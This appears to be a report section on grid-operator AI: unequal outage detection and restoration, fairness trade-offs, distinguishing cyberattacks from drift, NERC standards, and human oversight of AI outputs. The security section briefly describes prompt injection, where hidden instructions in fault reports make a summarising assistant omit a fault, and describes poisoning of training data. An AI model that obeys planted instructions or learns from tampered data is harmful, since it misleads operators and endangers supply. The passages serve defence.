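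NESO will need more than its current skip rate to judge the planned optimisers. They look several hours ahead, so they should sometimes save a cheap battery for a more expensive hour, which the five-minute method would count as an error. A fairer test would run the old and new systems on the same days and compare total cost, broken limits and the energy left in batteries before the evening peak. Like any shadow run, this test could not show how battery owners would bid under the new system.

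## Does the AI work equally well for every place and customer?

An AI system can lower the total cost of running a grid and still leave the same few villages waiting longest for repairs. Performance is unequal when accuracy or service is consistently worse for some places or groups of customers. This can happen even when the grid-wide total shows no statistical bias. For example, a demand forecast that is 50 MW too high for the towns and 50 MW too low for the villages is exactly right for the whole grid.

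### How unequal performance arises

The simplest cause is missing data. Suppose the invented region gets smart-meter data from 70% of homes, about the same share as Britain, and these homes are spread evenly. Its outage detector raises an alarm only after it receives messages from two homes on the same transformer. If a transformer serves 30 homes, the detector will almost always get two messages. If it serves three, the detector will get them only 78% of the time, even if every working meter sends its message. The detector therefore works less well in the countryside, where transformers tend to serve fewer homes.

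Some households also rarely appear in training data. *Prejudiced Futures?* (2025) describes how a consumption forecast trained mainly on affluent neighbourhoods may fail for poorer households that use few appliances or share a meter. Ofgem has a similar concern about digitally excluded customers. An AI tool for finding vulnerable customers could overlook some of them because they left few digital records.

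A model can also learn from past complaints. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, officials in Tallahassee, Florida, couldn't see in real time which homes lacked power, so they often prioritized repairs by the number of requests from each area. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, found that outages lasted 34% longer in areas with ten or fewer requests than in other areas. Outages also tended to be longer in poorer areas, with a correlation of −0.61 between income and duration. People made these decisions, but a model trained on the records could learn to give low priority to areas with few requests. The comparison covers one storm and does not adjust for damage, so it doesn't prove that fewer requests caused the longer outages.

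An optimiser can serve customers unequally even when its data is perfect and it works as designed. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that the most efficient way to keep a local network within its limits usually favours customers near the substation, so those at the far end have their solar output cut more often. In an emergency, an optimiser that counts only megawatts scores disconnecting a 5 MW factory the same as disconnecting 2,500 homes that together use 5 MW, even if some of those homes depend on medical equipment.

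### An example with urban and rural outages

Suppose the invented region's detector had this record over a year:

| Area | Outages | Found | Missed | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 93–97% |
| Rural | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Whole region | 550 | 515 | 35 | 93.6% | 91–95% |

The overall detection rate looks good because ten in eleven outages were urban, but the detector was four times as likely to miss a rural outage as an urban one. If it had found only 30 of the rural outages, the overall rate would still have been 91.8%.

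The last column gives the Wilson interval, a range of true detection rates that fit the record reasonably well:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of outages and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wilson interval works better for small groups than the textbook interval. If the detector found all ten outages in one village, the textbook formula would give 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson formula would give a range from 72% to 100%.

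The urban and rural intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The true gap may be larger, because the table omits unrecorded outages and there are fewer people to report an outage in rural areas.

However, the cause may be storms rather than rural equipment. Suppose the detector finds 97% of outages in calm weather and 70% in storms, in both areas. It would produce almost exactly these figures if storms caused 63% of rural outages and 7% of urban ones. Rural customers would be just as badly served, but staff would need to improve detection in storms rather than install rural sensors. Staff can test this explanation by comparing the two areas on storm days and calm days separately.

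Comparing many districts produces false alarms, just as testing many inputs for drift does. Staff can check whether a gap recurs in the next period's data before spending money on it.

### What to measure for each group

Detection is only one of the services that can differ between places. Staff can split these five measures by area and by customer group:

| Measure | What to compare | What can mislead |
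|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Error as a share of average demand | Raw errors are larger for groups that use more electricity |
| Detection delay | Time from loss of supply to alarm | The average leaves out outages that the detector never found |
| Restoration time | The median and the slowest tenth | Damage and travel distance also differ between areas |
| Curtailment | Share of available solar output that the operator turned down | Equal shares and equal kilowatts can give different rankings |
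| Calls on flexible demand | Number of calls, energy supplied and payment | More calls can mean more income or more inconvenience |

Curtailment shows how making a service more equal can reduce the total. Suppose ten homes on a rural line in the invented region have identical solar panels. The most efficient plan lets the five homes nearest the substation export 6 kW each and the other five 2 kW each, or 40 kW altogether. If all ten must export the same amount, the line can take only 3.5 kW from each, or 35 kW. The price of fairness is the share of the total that the more equal plan gives up:

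$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{U - F}{U} = \frac{40 - 35}{40} = 12.5\%$$

where $U$ is the total under the efficient plan and $F$ is the total under the fair one. De Carvalho and colleagues found that few studies of local networks calculate this price. They also found no agreed definition of fairness. If the panels differed in size, an equal number of kilowatts for each home and an equal share of each home's potential output would both have defenders.

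### Are AI forecasts worse for some households?

There is little evidence on whether AI forecasts work equally well across places and customers. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on London households, grouped by a commercial classification of neighbourhoods. Each model used four days of hourly readings to forecast the next week. The mean squared error was 0.22–0.23 for the "Affluent" group, about twice the 0.10–0.11 for the "Adversity" group. Affluent households also used more electricity, which probably explains much of the difference, so the result does not show that the models work better for poorer households.

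The smallest group, "Challenged", had errors between 0.13 and 0.19, but it contained only seven households. The standard error was 0.07 to 0.11, so the true error for such households could be lower than for the Adversity group or far higher. Within each of the three larger groups, all nine models performed almost equally well, so an operator that found a gap between groups would probably gain more from better data than from a different model.

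The same researchers tested 73 US homes and found errors of about 1.3 for town houses and 0.5 for detached single-family homes. They attribute the differences between building types to how much electricity each type uses, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the single-family homes used the most. The data included only about 15 town houses, so a few unusual homes could have caused the gap.

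*Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) describes a model that correctly classified 75.5% of cases across four storms. In this model, an increase of one standard deviation in a neighbourhood's social vulnerability raises the odds of an outage by 49%, so a neighbourhood with a 20% chance of an outage would have a 27% chance. An operator could use such predictions to send crews to vulnerable areas early, but would first need to know whether the model is as accurate in those areas as it is overall.

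### Unequal outages that AI could inherit

There is much stronger evidence that outages themselves are unequal. The largest studies examine storms and repairs rather than AI.

In *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023) studied eight hurricanes in 588 counties of the US Southeast. They measured how long each county took to get from peak outages to fewer than 5% of customers without power. After they adjusted for factors such as wind speed, flood risk and the number of customers affected, each ten-percentile-point increase in socioeconomic vulnerability was associated with outages lasting 6.1% (about 170 minutes) longer. The association was positive in seven of the eight storms, but individually statistically significant in only two. A county's share of ethnic minority residents was not significantly associated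 with outage duration.

In *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026) used satellite images of night-time light to study 30 hurricanes, with 156,032 observations of individual neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods ten percentile points higher on an index of minority population and limited English were 3.5 points more likely to lose power. Adjusting for tree cover and paved surfaces cut this difference to 0.7 points, which was still significant. Neighbourhoods with more crowded housing, mobile homes and households without cars recovered more slowly. Satellites measure outdoor light rather than supply to homes, and cloud hid some of the neighbourhoods with the heaviest rain.

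The two studies disagree about which disadvantages matter, partly because one measures how long outages last in each county and the other mainly measures who loses power. An operator should therefore check several characteristics, not just income. Rural areas can also have longer outages. *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022) reports that after Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, outages lasted disproportionately long in rural and lower-income municipalities, while San Juan's wealthiest neighbourhood got its power back soonest.

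AI could continue these patterns even if its predictions were accurate. Suppose a model correctly learns that repairs take longer in poorer districts because the equipment there is older. If the scheduling software then puts the quickest repairs first, those districts will keep waiting longest. Checking the model's predictions for errors would not reveal this problem.

### Equal error or equal outcome?

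Some researchers define fairness as equal error across groups. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (2024) found consistently larger errors for rural counties than for urban ones. The paper argues that errors should be similar because officials used case numbers to allocate resources such as hospital beds. The same reasoning applies to a grid operator that uses fault forecasts to decide where to station crews before a storm.

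For forecasts that give a range, equal error can mean equal coverage, where coverage is how often the actual value falls within the range. Coverage can be good overall but poor for some customers or at some hours of the day. Jiang and colleagues corrected such a gap between income groups in forecasts of repair times by adjusting each group's range using that group's past errors. In their test, coverage reached the 90% target in low-income areas and fell slightly in high-income ones.

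Equal error has two weaknesses as a goal. An operator can achieve it by making the better forecasts worse, which helps nobody. Equal error also does not guarantee equal service. If the invented region's detector found 95% of outages everywhere, rural customers could still wait two hours longer because crews have further to drive. Making the waits equal would require extra effort in rural areas, such as a second depot, which all customers would probably pay for. It makes sense to report both the errors, to judge the AI, and the outcomes for customers, to judge the service.

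### Is it unfair to restore the most customers first?

US companies usually restore critical infrastructure first, then businesses, then as many households as possible as quickly as possible. Ganz and colleagues call this "procedurally fair" because the same rule applies to everyone, but the rule does not account for how well people can cope without power.

Suppose a crew in the invented region has two jobs. One takes three hours and restores power to 600 urban customers, and the other takes two hours and restores power to 20 rural customers. Doing the urban job first results in 1,900 customer-hours without power, compared with 3,040 if the rural job goes first. The usual rule, which puts the urban job first, is clearly better on this measure. But it leaves the rural customers without power for five hours, which is dangerous if one of them has a breathing machine with a four-hour battery.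 The company could deliver a generator, or set a maximum wait for such customers and restore the most people first within that limit.

Ganz and colleagues accept that prioritizing vulnerable communities could lengthen outages overall. They also suggest strengthening the grid in those communities, which would partly avoid this trade-off.

Fairness need not cost time if the existing order is inefficient. Jiang and colleagues simulated repairs in 55 areas of Tallahassee, using an AI scheduler that had to limit the gap between income groups. They measured the gap as the average number of hours by which one group's outage times would have to shift to match another's, taking the two groups that differed most:

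| Order of repairs | Average outage (hours) | Gap between income groups (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual order in 2018 | 57.5 | 17.3 |
| Conventional route planning | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| AI with a limit on the gap | 45.8 | 8.7 |

The AI schedule was faster and more equal. However, about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap came from conventional route planning, which had no fairness goal. The simulation sent a repair team to one area at a time, which is much simpler than restoring a real city after a hurricane.

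Decisions about whom to disconnect must be quick as well as fair. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to cut the calculation time to milliseconds while balancing cost against unfairness to particular regions. They tested the method on simulated grids, so an operator would still need to record which areas it disconnects in practice.

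### Who gains from flexible demand?

Companies that pay customers to use less electricity, or to discharge their batteries, tend to call on those who can respond most cheaply. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that pricing for profit alone puts less flexible customers at a disadvantage. In data from a Norwegian experiment, the more flexible households had higher incomes.

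The researchers simulated three fairness rules using the Norwegian data. "Benefit" here means a customer's payment minus the cost and inconvenience of responding:

| What the rule makes equal | Change in customers' total benefit | Change in company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supplied | +11.9% | −0.7% |
| Price paid | +29.4% | −2.3% |
| Benefit to each customer | +50.5% | −6.5% |

A company cannot usefully ensure that all customers receive the same price, supply the same energy and benefit equally. If two customers receive the same price and supply the same energy, the one who finds it easier to respond benefits more. Their benefits are equal only if neither supplies anything, and then the company earns nothing.

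In the researchers' theoretical model, equal prices never helped the less flexible customers, and strictly enforcing them could exclude those customers altogether, whereas equal benefit protected them. Monitoring only prices could therefore show an improvement while poorer households dropped out. The choice of measure is a policy decision, as the researchers note, and an operator should make it before looking at the results.

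### Testing without sensitive data

Network companies generally do not know their customers' income or ethnicity, and many customers would object to being asked. A model that leaves out these details can still discriminate, because other inputs, such as postcode, can act as proxies for them. *Prejudiced Futures?* discusses this problem.

Staff can instead match outage records to census figures for each neighbourhood, much as Lim and colleagues matched satellite images. This requires no personal details, but it can make a disparity look much smaller than it is. Suppose a detector finds 80% of outages that affect low-income homes and 95% of other outages. It would find 89% of outages in a neighbourhood where 40% of them affect low-income homes, and 93.5% in one where 10% do. Comparing the two neighbourhoods would show a gap of only 4.5 percentage points, when the gap between low-income and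 other homes is 15.

A small gap between neighbourhoods is therefore weak evidence of equal service. An operator could follow up with a voluntary survey, or ask an independent body to link the records and return only group totals. Guessing customers' circumstances from their meter readings would be riskier. Ofgem warns that AI can infer social and economic characteristics from household consumption without customers knowing.

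### Recording who gains and who loses

Ofgem's guidance includes several examples relevant to unequal performance. Companies that use AI to find vulnerable customers should test whether it reinforces existing bias, and should have other ways to reach people who are digitally excluded. Companies that use AI forecasts should understand the biases in those forecasts. When AI influences how a company manages the grid to meet local needs, the company should be able to explain the adjustments. Britain's distribution licence already requires network companies to treat customers fairly, whether or not they use AI.

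Frontier Economics, a consultancy that is discussing AI governance with companies, goes further in its *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026). It proposes that firms record who benefits from each higher-impact AI system, who bears the risks, which alternatives they considered and what would make them reconsider. For the invented region's detector, the company could record that rural customers face four times the risk of a missed outage, and that it will review the system if rural detection stays below 85% for another year.

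Frontier Economics also notes that some patterns are visible only across several firms. Suppose five network companies use the same detector, and each finds eight of its ten rural outages. Each company's confidence interval for the rural detection rate runs from 49% to 94%. That is too wide to rule out the urban rate of about 95%, which is itself uncertain. Combining the five companies' records gives 40 of 50 outages found and narrows the interval to 67–89%. Only Ofgem, or another body with all five records, could tell that rural customers were getting a worse service.

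## How can an operator tell an attack from drift or a faulty sensor?

If the invented region's outage detector finds half as many rural outages as it did last month, the cause may be drift from a change in the network, faulty sensors, or tampering with the data. Staff need to correct or retrain the model if it has drifted and repair the sensors if they are faulty. An attack is more urgent, because staff have to cut off the intruder's access and preserve evidence. Mistaking tampered data for drift can make things worse, because retraining on that data builds the tampering into the model.

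### How someone could compromise grid AI

The most direct way to make a sound model give a bad answer is to falsify its measurements, such as meter readings, temperatures or a battery's reported state of charge. Some of the links that carry these measurements are poorly protected. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) notes that control data often crosses telecoms companies' networks without encryption. Operators can encrypt their own links, but weather data may come from a public source that they don't control, so they also need a second source to compare it with.

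Corrupted training data is harder to notice, because it does no harm until the next retraining. The new model might forecast too little demand on cold evenings. Operators can limit who can edit past records and check those records against a separate copy, such as the one used for billing. An intruder with access to the right server could also alter the model itself.

A tampered supplier update could affect many operators at once. The accidental firmware fault at the Hornsdale battery went uncorrected for over three months, and a deliberate change could be just as hard to spot. Operators should check where each update came from and test the equipment after installing it.

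Language models may follow instructions hidden in emails, fault reports and web pages that other people wrote, a problem known as prompt injection. An assistant that summarises faults for the next shift might leave one out because of such an instruction. The best protection is to limit what the assistant can do. Misleading text does much less damage if the assistant can't send commands to equipment and staff can open the original reports.

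Attackers have targeted power companies and their suppliers. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions attacks on three Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and on a major US provider of demand forecasts in 2018. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* describes a coordinated attack on European wind and solar power in December 2025, though Dragos sells security monitoring and so benefits if the threat looks serious. Neither source describes tampering with an AI model, and the risk to models is mostly an inference from attacks on the systems around them.

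### Diagnosing one sudden forecast error

At 15:30 on a January day, the invented region's model forecasts demand of 9,000 MW for 18:00. At 16:00 it forecasts 8,300 MW for the same hour. The fallback, which runs in parallel, forecasts 8,950 MW. The fallback is off by 300 MW on average, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't by itself prove that the model is wrong, but demand forecasts rarely fall by 700 MW in half an hour.

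Staff protect the supply before they look for the cause. They plan for the higher figure, raise the reserve for forecast error to the 650 MW that the fallback requires, pause any automatic learning and save a copy of the inputs.

They start with the demand readings, because the model uses recent demand as an input. The physics of power flow provides a check:

$$\text{demand} = \text{generation} + \text{imports} - \text{exports} - \text{losses}$$

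At 16:00, power stations, wind farms and batteries supply 7,900 MW, imports add 300 MW, exports are zero and the wires lose about 200 MW, so demand should be about 8,000 MW. The demand readings add up to 7,985 MW, which is close enough. The power flowing into each substation must also equal the power flowing out. A single false reading upsets the balance at its own substation, so staff know where to look.

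Staff next check the weather data. The latest file predicts 9 °C for 18:00, while the previous one predicted 2 °C. A second weather service still predicts 2 °C, and thermometers at three substations read between 2 and 3 °C. This comparison is useful only if the sources are independent, since two services may sell the same national forecast under different names. When staff re-run the model with 2 °C, it forecasts 9,000 MW again, so the temperature explains the whole error and drift does not.

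Staff also check whether anyone has altered the model. They calculate its hash, a short code that changes completely if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash they recorded when they approved the model. They keep the recorded hash where an intruder on the model's server can't change it. *Software Integrity* (Ferris, 2024) lists hashes and digital signatures among the ways to verify software, and both also work for model files. Here the hashes match, so rolling back to an earlier version would not help, but the match doesn't show whether the training data was clean.

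The operator still has to find out where the 9 °C came from. The weather service confirms that its original file gave 2 °C, so the figure changed after the service sent it. The region's network records show that at 15:40 someone used a maintenance account to log in to the server that receives weather files, although nobody had approved any work on it.

Because of that login, staff treat the data error as a suspected attack. If the records had shown an approved software update at 15:40 instead, a bug in the new version would have been the more likely cause. Staff disconnect the server, keep copies of its memory and records for investigators, and switch the model to the second weather service.

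### Where the signs overlap

| Sign | Drift | Faulty sensor or data feed | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the error | Usually slow; sudden after a lockdown or a new data centre | Usually sudden; slow if a sensor gradually loses accuracy | Sudden, or slow if the attacker wants to avoid notice |
| Independent sensors | Agree | One disagrees with the others | Disagree, unless the attacker changed them all |
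| Power-flow checks | Pass | Often fail at one place | Fail, unless the false readings fit together |
| Model fingerprint | Matches | Matches | Differs if someone altered the model; matches if they altered only the data |
| Network records | Nothing unusual | Perhaps a restart or lost connection | Perhaps an unapproved login; nothing if the tampering happened at a supplier |
| Re-run with corrected inputs | Still wrong | Right | Right if only live inputs were false; wrong if the model or its training data is corrupt |

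No row separates all three causes in every case. An attacker who lowers temperature readings by a tenth of a degree each week would produce much the same errors as an ageing thermometer. A forecast that stays wrong after staff correct its inputs could mean concept drift or corrupted training data. To tell these two apart, staff can compare the training records with a protected copy, then retrain the model on the copy and see whether the error disappears.

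Attacks are also much rarer than faults, so a suspicious sign usually has an innocent cause. Suppose a region has 200 sudden input errors a year and one is an attack. If an unexplained login accompanies 90% of attacks and 5% of faults, it will accompany about ten faults a year and at most one attack. An error with an unexplained login therefore has about an 8% chance of being an attack. If a second sign is equally informative and independent of the first, finding both raises the chance to about 62%. In practice, signs are often linked, so the second adds less evidence. For example, a power failure at a substation can cause both a sensor restart and an engineer's login.

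Staff can act before they are sure of the cause. If they have a working fallback, disconnecting a suspect server for an afternoon does little harm, even if the problem turns out to be a bug.

### What simulated attacks show

*A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* tests a way to make demand forecasts resist corrupted training data. The forecasts come from a standard regression model called Tao's vanilla benchmark. The simulated attacks raise or lower a randomly chosen share of past demand readings by a set percentage.

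The effect on an unprotected regression model is easy to estimate. If a share $k$ of the readings is too high by an average fraction $p$, the corrupted forecast is roughly

$$\hat{y}_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (1 + kp)\,\hat{y}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast the model would have made with clean data. If 30% of the invented region's records were 20% too high, the forecast would be about 6% too high, or 600 MW at the 10,000 MW peak. Testing the model on other records from the same corrupted set would not reveal the error, because those records would be too high as well. Comparing live forecasts with live meters would reveal it within days.

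Random changes are a convenient way to simulate tampering, but they are probably easier to catch than a careful attacker's changes. A reading 20% above its neighbours stands out more than a small change to the readings from every cold evening. The simulation also assumes the attacker can already edit the records, so it can measure the harm from that access but not how likely anyone is to get it.

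*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines tampered weather inputs after a power cut. Operators reconnect customers in stages, using a demand forecast to judge how many the network can supply at each stage. If the forecast is too low, they may reconnect too many, and the restoration fails. In the invented region, suppose a damaged part of the network can supply 500 MW. A tampered forecast puts demand in the next three districts at 450 MW, but actual demand is 560 MW, so reconnecting them overloads the network. Staff cannot check the forecast against metered demand, because customers without power use no electricity. According to the study, an attacker could alter public weather data without entering the operator's own network, so the operator's network records would contain no sign of the attack.

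Some false readings leave the total unchanged. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) includes attacks that appear to move demand from one place to another, and measures their size by the largest percentage change at any one place:

$$\sum_i \Delta Z_i = 0, \qquad \tau = \max_i \left|\frac{\Delta Z_i}{Z_i}\right| \times 100\%$$

Here $Z_i$ is the true demand at place $i$ and $\Delta Z_i$ is the false change. If one substation's reading rises from 400 to 460 MW and another's falls from 300 to 240 MW, the total stays at 700 MW and $\tau$ is 20%. A drift detector that tracks the region's total demand would detect no change, but an optimiser might send too little power to the second substation.

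The chance of detecting a false reading depends heavily on the size of the change. Suppose noise in the measured power balance at a substation has a standard deviation of 10 MW, and any mismatch above 30 MW triggers an alarm. A single check would detect a false change of 60 MW 99.9% of the time, but a change of 20 MW only 16% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more small changes but cause more false alarms, and even at 30 MW, noise would cause about 13 a day across 100 substations checked every half-hour. The check cannot detect an attacker who also changes the readings on the connected lines so that everything balances. To catch that, the operator needs extra sensors whose readings arrive by a separate route.

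All three studies use simulated attacks, and real grid data is messier because sensors fail, crews switch lines for maintenance and meter readings arrive late. If a test contains only normal and attacked readings, a detector can score well by flagging anything unusual, even if it can't distinguish an attack from drift or a fault. Testing for that ability would require data with realistic examples of all three.

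### What the cybersecurity agencies ask of operators

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners that included agencies from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. One of its main points is to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

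The agencies ask operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to record inputs and outputs with their times. The AI should have its own identity in these records, because if it shares an account with engineers, investigators can't tell whether the software or a person made a particular change.

The agencies treat drift as a threat to safety as well as accuracy. They recommend setting limits for safe behaviour, since a breach can reveal drift, an altered model or a security problem. They also recommend deciding in advance how poor performance must get before a non-AI system takes over, but leave the thresholds to each operator. They advise refining models continuously with new data, but warn that attackers may corrupt it. An operator can act on both points by checking new data before the model learns from it.

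To keep AI separate from control networks, the agencies prefer that the control network send data out and that the AI have no permanent way in. An intruder who takes over the AI then can't use it to reach the equipment. This suits a forecast that staff read on a separate screen, but it is harder to apply to automatic battery dispatch, because the instructions have to travel back in. The return path should then accept only instructions in a fixed format, and an independent program should check them against limits.

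Every process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Incident response plans should cover what to do if the AI fails or is attacked, including how to bypass it.

The agencies are strictest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models can give plausible but false answers, and their reasoning is hard to audit. The guidance places them mainly in business networks, where they can work on data exported from the control network.

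*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers, rules out generative AI acting alone in the most critical systems but would let other machine learning do so, on the grounds that its behaviour is predictable enough to test. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting active control by any AI without a person involved. The agencies' caution seems better founded where tampering is a concern, because a predictable model will still give the same wrong answer each time it receives the same false reading.

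In an invented case from the suppliers' briefing, an operator raises the power limit for an electric-car charging station based on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, and the local line overloads and disconnects. The fictional investigators find that software checks against live grid measurements would have warned the operator sooner.

### What North American standards require

Operators of the main North American grids must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The current rule on configuration changes, CIP-010-4, requires them to keep a record, called a baseline, of each covered system's operating system, other software, open network ports and security patches, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* explains. This kind of baseline is unrelated to a baseline forecast.

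A new version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, relies less on a fixed record. Staff must approve any change that affects security controls, such as passwords, network access or security event logging, and then verify that those controls still work. Before installing software, they must confirm who supplied it and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. For the systems with the greatest potential impact on the grid, staff must also test changes beforehand and look for unauthorised ones at least once every 35 days. A half-hourly forecast runs 1,680 times in 35 days, so an operator should check the forecasting model's fingerprint much more often.

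The US energy regulator, FERC, approved this version and ten other revised standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect on 1 July 2028, though operators may adopt them sooner, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Some requirements, including the 35-day check, apply only as far as a system can meet them. An operator with a sealed device that can't be checked may use another safeguard instead, and a supplier's sealed AI product could plausibly fall under this exception. FERC worried that nobody would oversee such exceptions, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for them and require operators to report them.

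Models that update themselves fit poorly under either version of the rule. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* notes that the CIP standards were not written with such systems in mind. If a model's parameters count as software under the current rule, every half-hourly update changes the recorded configuration. Under the new rule, an update that changes the forecast but no security control may need no approval. Operators can also approve automated changes in advance, but they then approve the updating process without seeing the model versions it will produce.

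Fingerprints don't work in the usual way for these models either, because every legitimate update changes the fingerprint. Staff can instead fingerprint the learning program, repeat each day's updates from the daily copy and readings they already store, and compare the result with the live model. If the two match, nobody has altered the model except through its data. This works only if the calculation gives exactly the same result each time, and it can't detect false readings.

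Other standards cover activity inside the network. CIP-015-1 requires operators to have methods for "detecting and evaluating anomalous network activity", in the wording quoted by WECC, which oversees compliance in western North America. Dragos reports that control centres must comply by October 2028. In August 2026, FERC approved an extended version that adds systems such as firewalls and door-access servers in stages until October 2031. Dragos found adequate network monitoring at only 46% of the industrial sites it assessed, though companies that pay for an assessment are not a random sample.

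Network monitoring could have detected the 15:40 login in the invented region. It compares current activity with normal activity, so staff need to record which connections each AI system uses and when. Otherwise a monthly retraining that copies three years of meter data overnight could look like theft. Network monitoring would miss tampering at the weather service itself, because the altered data would arrive through the usual connection and look normal.

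NERC's roadmap found that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is outside the medium- and high-impact categories that the stricter rules cover. It also recommended giving higher priority to a standards project on cloud services. NERC is exploring a parallel, more flexible set of standards for cloud and third-party systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Such standards matter for AI because suppliers often run forecasting models on their own computers.

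### Why security patches need accuracy checks

A security patch can make a forecast worse without changing the model, for example by altering how a server rounds numbers, reads a file or handles time zones. Suppose a patch made the invented region's model treat 18:00 as 17:00. If demand rose from 8,000 MW at 17:00 to 9,000 MW at 18:00, the forecast for 18:00 would be about 1,000 MW too low. The forecasts would be too high later in the evening as demand fell, so the day's mean error might look normal.

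The test in CIP-010-5 would not necessarily catch this, because it is meant to confirm that security controls still work. Operators need a separate accuracy check. They can store the inputs and outputs of 200 past forecasts, including some from extreme days, and rerun the inputs after each patch. If any result differs by more than 1 MW, staff should find out why before the patched system goes back into use. This takes minutes once automated, but it won't reveal a problem with live data, so staff should also compare the live forecast closely with the fallback for the first day. Patches to weather servers and meters need the same attention as patches to the model's own computer.

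The number of known software flaws surged in 2026, largely because AI has made them easier to find. Each flaw that affects an operator's systems means another patch to install and another accuracy check. NERC had already reported persistent gaps in patching and configuration management in its January roadmap. Suppose the invented region used to install patches on 12 days a year and now installs them on 60. If each accuracy check takes three hours by hand, the yearly total rises from 36 hours to 180. Postponing patches would save time but leave known flaws open to attackers. Staff can instead automate the check, first patch the flaws that attackers are already using or can reach from outside, and install the remaining patches in groups.

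Frequent patching also makes errors harder to diagnose. With 12 evenly spaced patch days a year, about 7% of days fall within the two days after a patch, so an error in that period is fairly clear evidence of a problem with the patch. With 60 patch days, the share is 33%, and many errors will follow a patch by coincidence. Staff then need to know exactly which server changed and at what minute, and be able to rerun the forecast on an unpatched copy.

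## Can control-room staff tell when the AI is wrong?

Automatic checks miss some errors, often leaving the person on shift as the last safeguard. For example, a dispatch plan may look sensible but depend on a line that a crew took out of service an hour ago. Grid operators rely on staff to notice such errors, but there is little evidence yet of how often staff do.

### What human oversight requires

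Suppose the AI in the invented region proposes discharging 300 MW of batteries to relieve an overloaded line. The engineer on shift needs enough time to examine the proposal before the line overheats. The engineer also needs information that does not come from the AI, such as readings from the line itself, because a screen that repeats the AI's summary can't be used to check it. Staff must have the authority to refuse the proposal without asking a manager first. They also need recent practice working without the AI, because if they refuse, they have to relieve the line some other way.

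Cassiadoro and colleagues say control-room staff will accept a new tool only if they can, among other things, take manual control. Participants in a workshop described in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) wanted operators to have the power and skill to challenge AI outputs. They were discussing a tool for equipment records, and their views are not Ofgem policy.

Oversight can fail in several ways:

| Problem | What happens | Possible sign in the records |
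|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Staff accept a wrong output although they could have found out that it was wrong | They approve nearly everything, including errors planted as a test |
| Unwarranted distrust | Staff reject outputs that are right | Forecasts get worse after staff change them |
| Alarm overload | Alarms arrive faster than staff can assess them | Staff close alarms without opening the details |
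| Loss of skill | Staff get worse at a task because the AI usually does it | They are slower or less accurate in sessions without the AI |

A disturbance that sets off 1,000 alarms in ten minutes leaves operators an average of 0.6 seconds for each. An AI system that adds its own warnings can make this worse, even if every warning is correct. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) treats the operator's attention as a budget. Its AI agents proposed ways to relieve overloaded lines and could warn the operator in advance when they had low confidence in a proposal, but each warning used up some of the budget. An agent that warned about everything would have none left for when the grid was in danger. The method depends on accurate confidence estimates, so it does not protect against mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

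Skill loss is harder to see because it does no harm until the AI fails. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some tasks with serious consequences are so rare that a staff member may never perform them in a career, but must still be able to do them. AI could make everyday tasks just as rare for staff. If a model has forecast demand for five years, a forecaster hired in the second year may never have made a forecast by hand. NERC's training standard already requires operators to check that staff can perform each task that affects reliability, so operators could run some of those checks with the AI switched off.

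### Do staff think they would notice?

In a survey that NERC published in 2024, 53% of respondents agreed that they would know when AI was giving them a bad answer, and 47% disagreed. This result is not reassuring, because demand forecasting, the most advanced use of AI in the survey, is also the easiest to check.

The survey result is also imprecise, because the survey drew only 47 responses. If everyone answered this question, 25 agreed and 22 did not. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share who agree could plausibly be from 39% to 67%. The percentages alone do not show how many people answered. They would fit a split of 8 to 7 equally well, and the range would then be 30% to 75%.

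The question also measured confidence rather than ability. Someone who has never noticed a bad answer may, for that reason, feel surer of spotting one than a colleague who has caught several.

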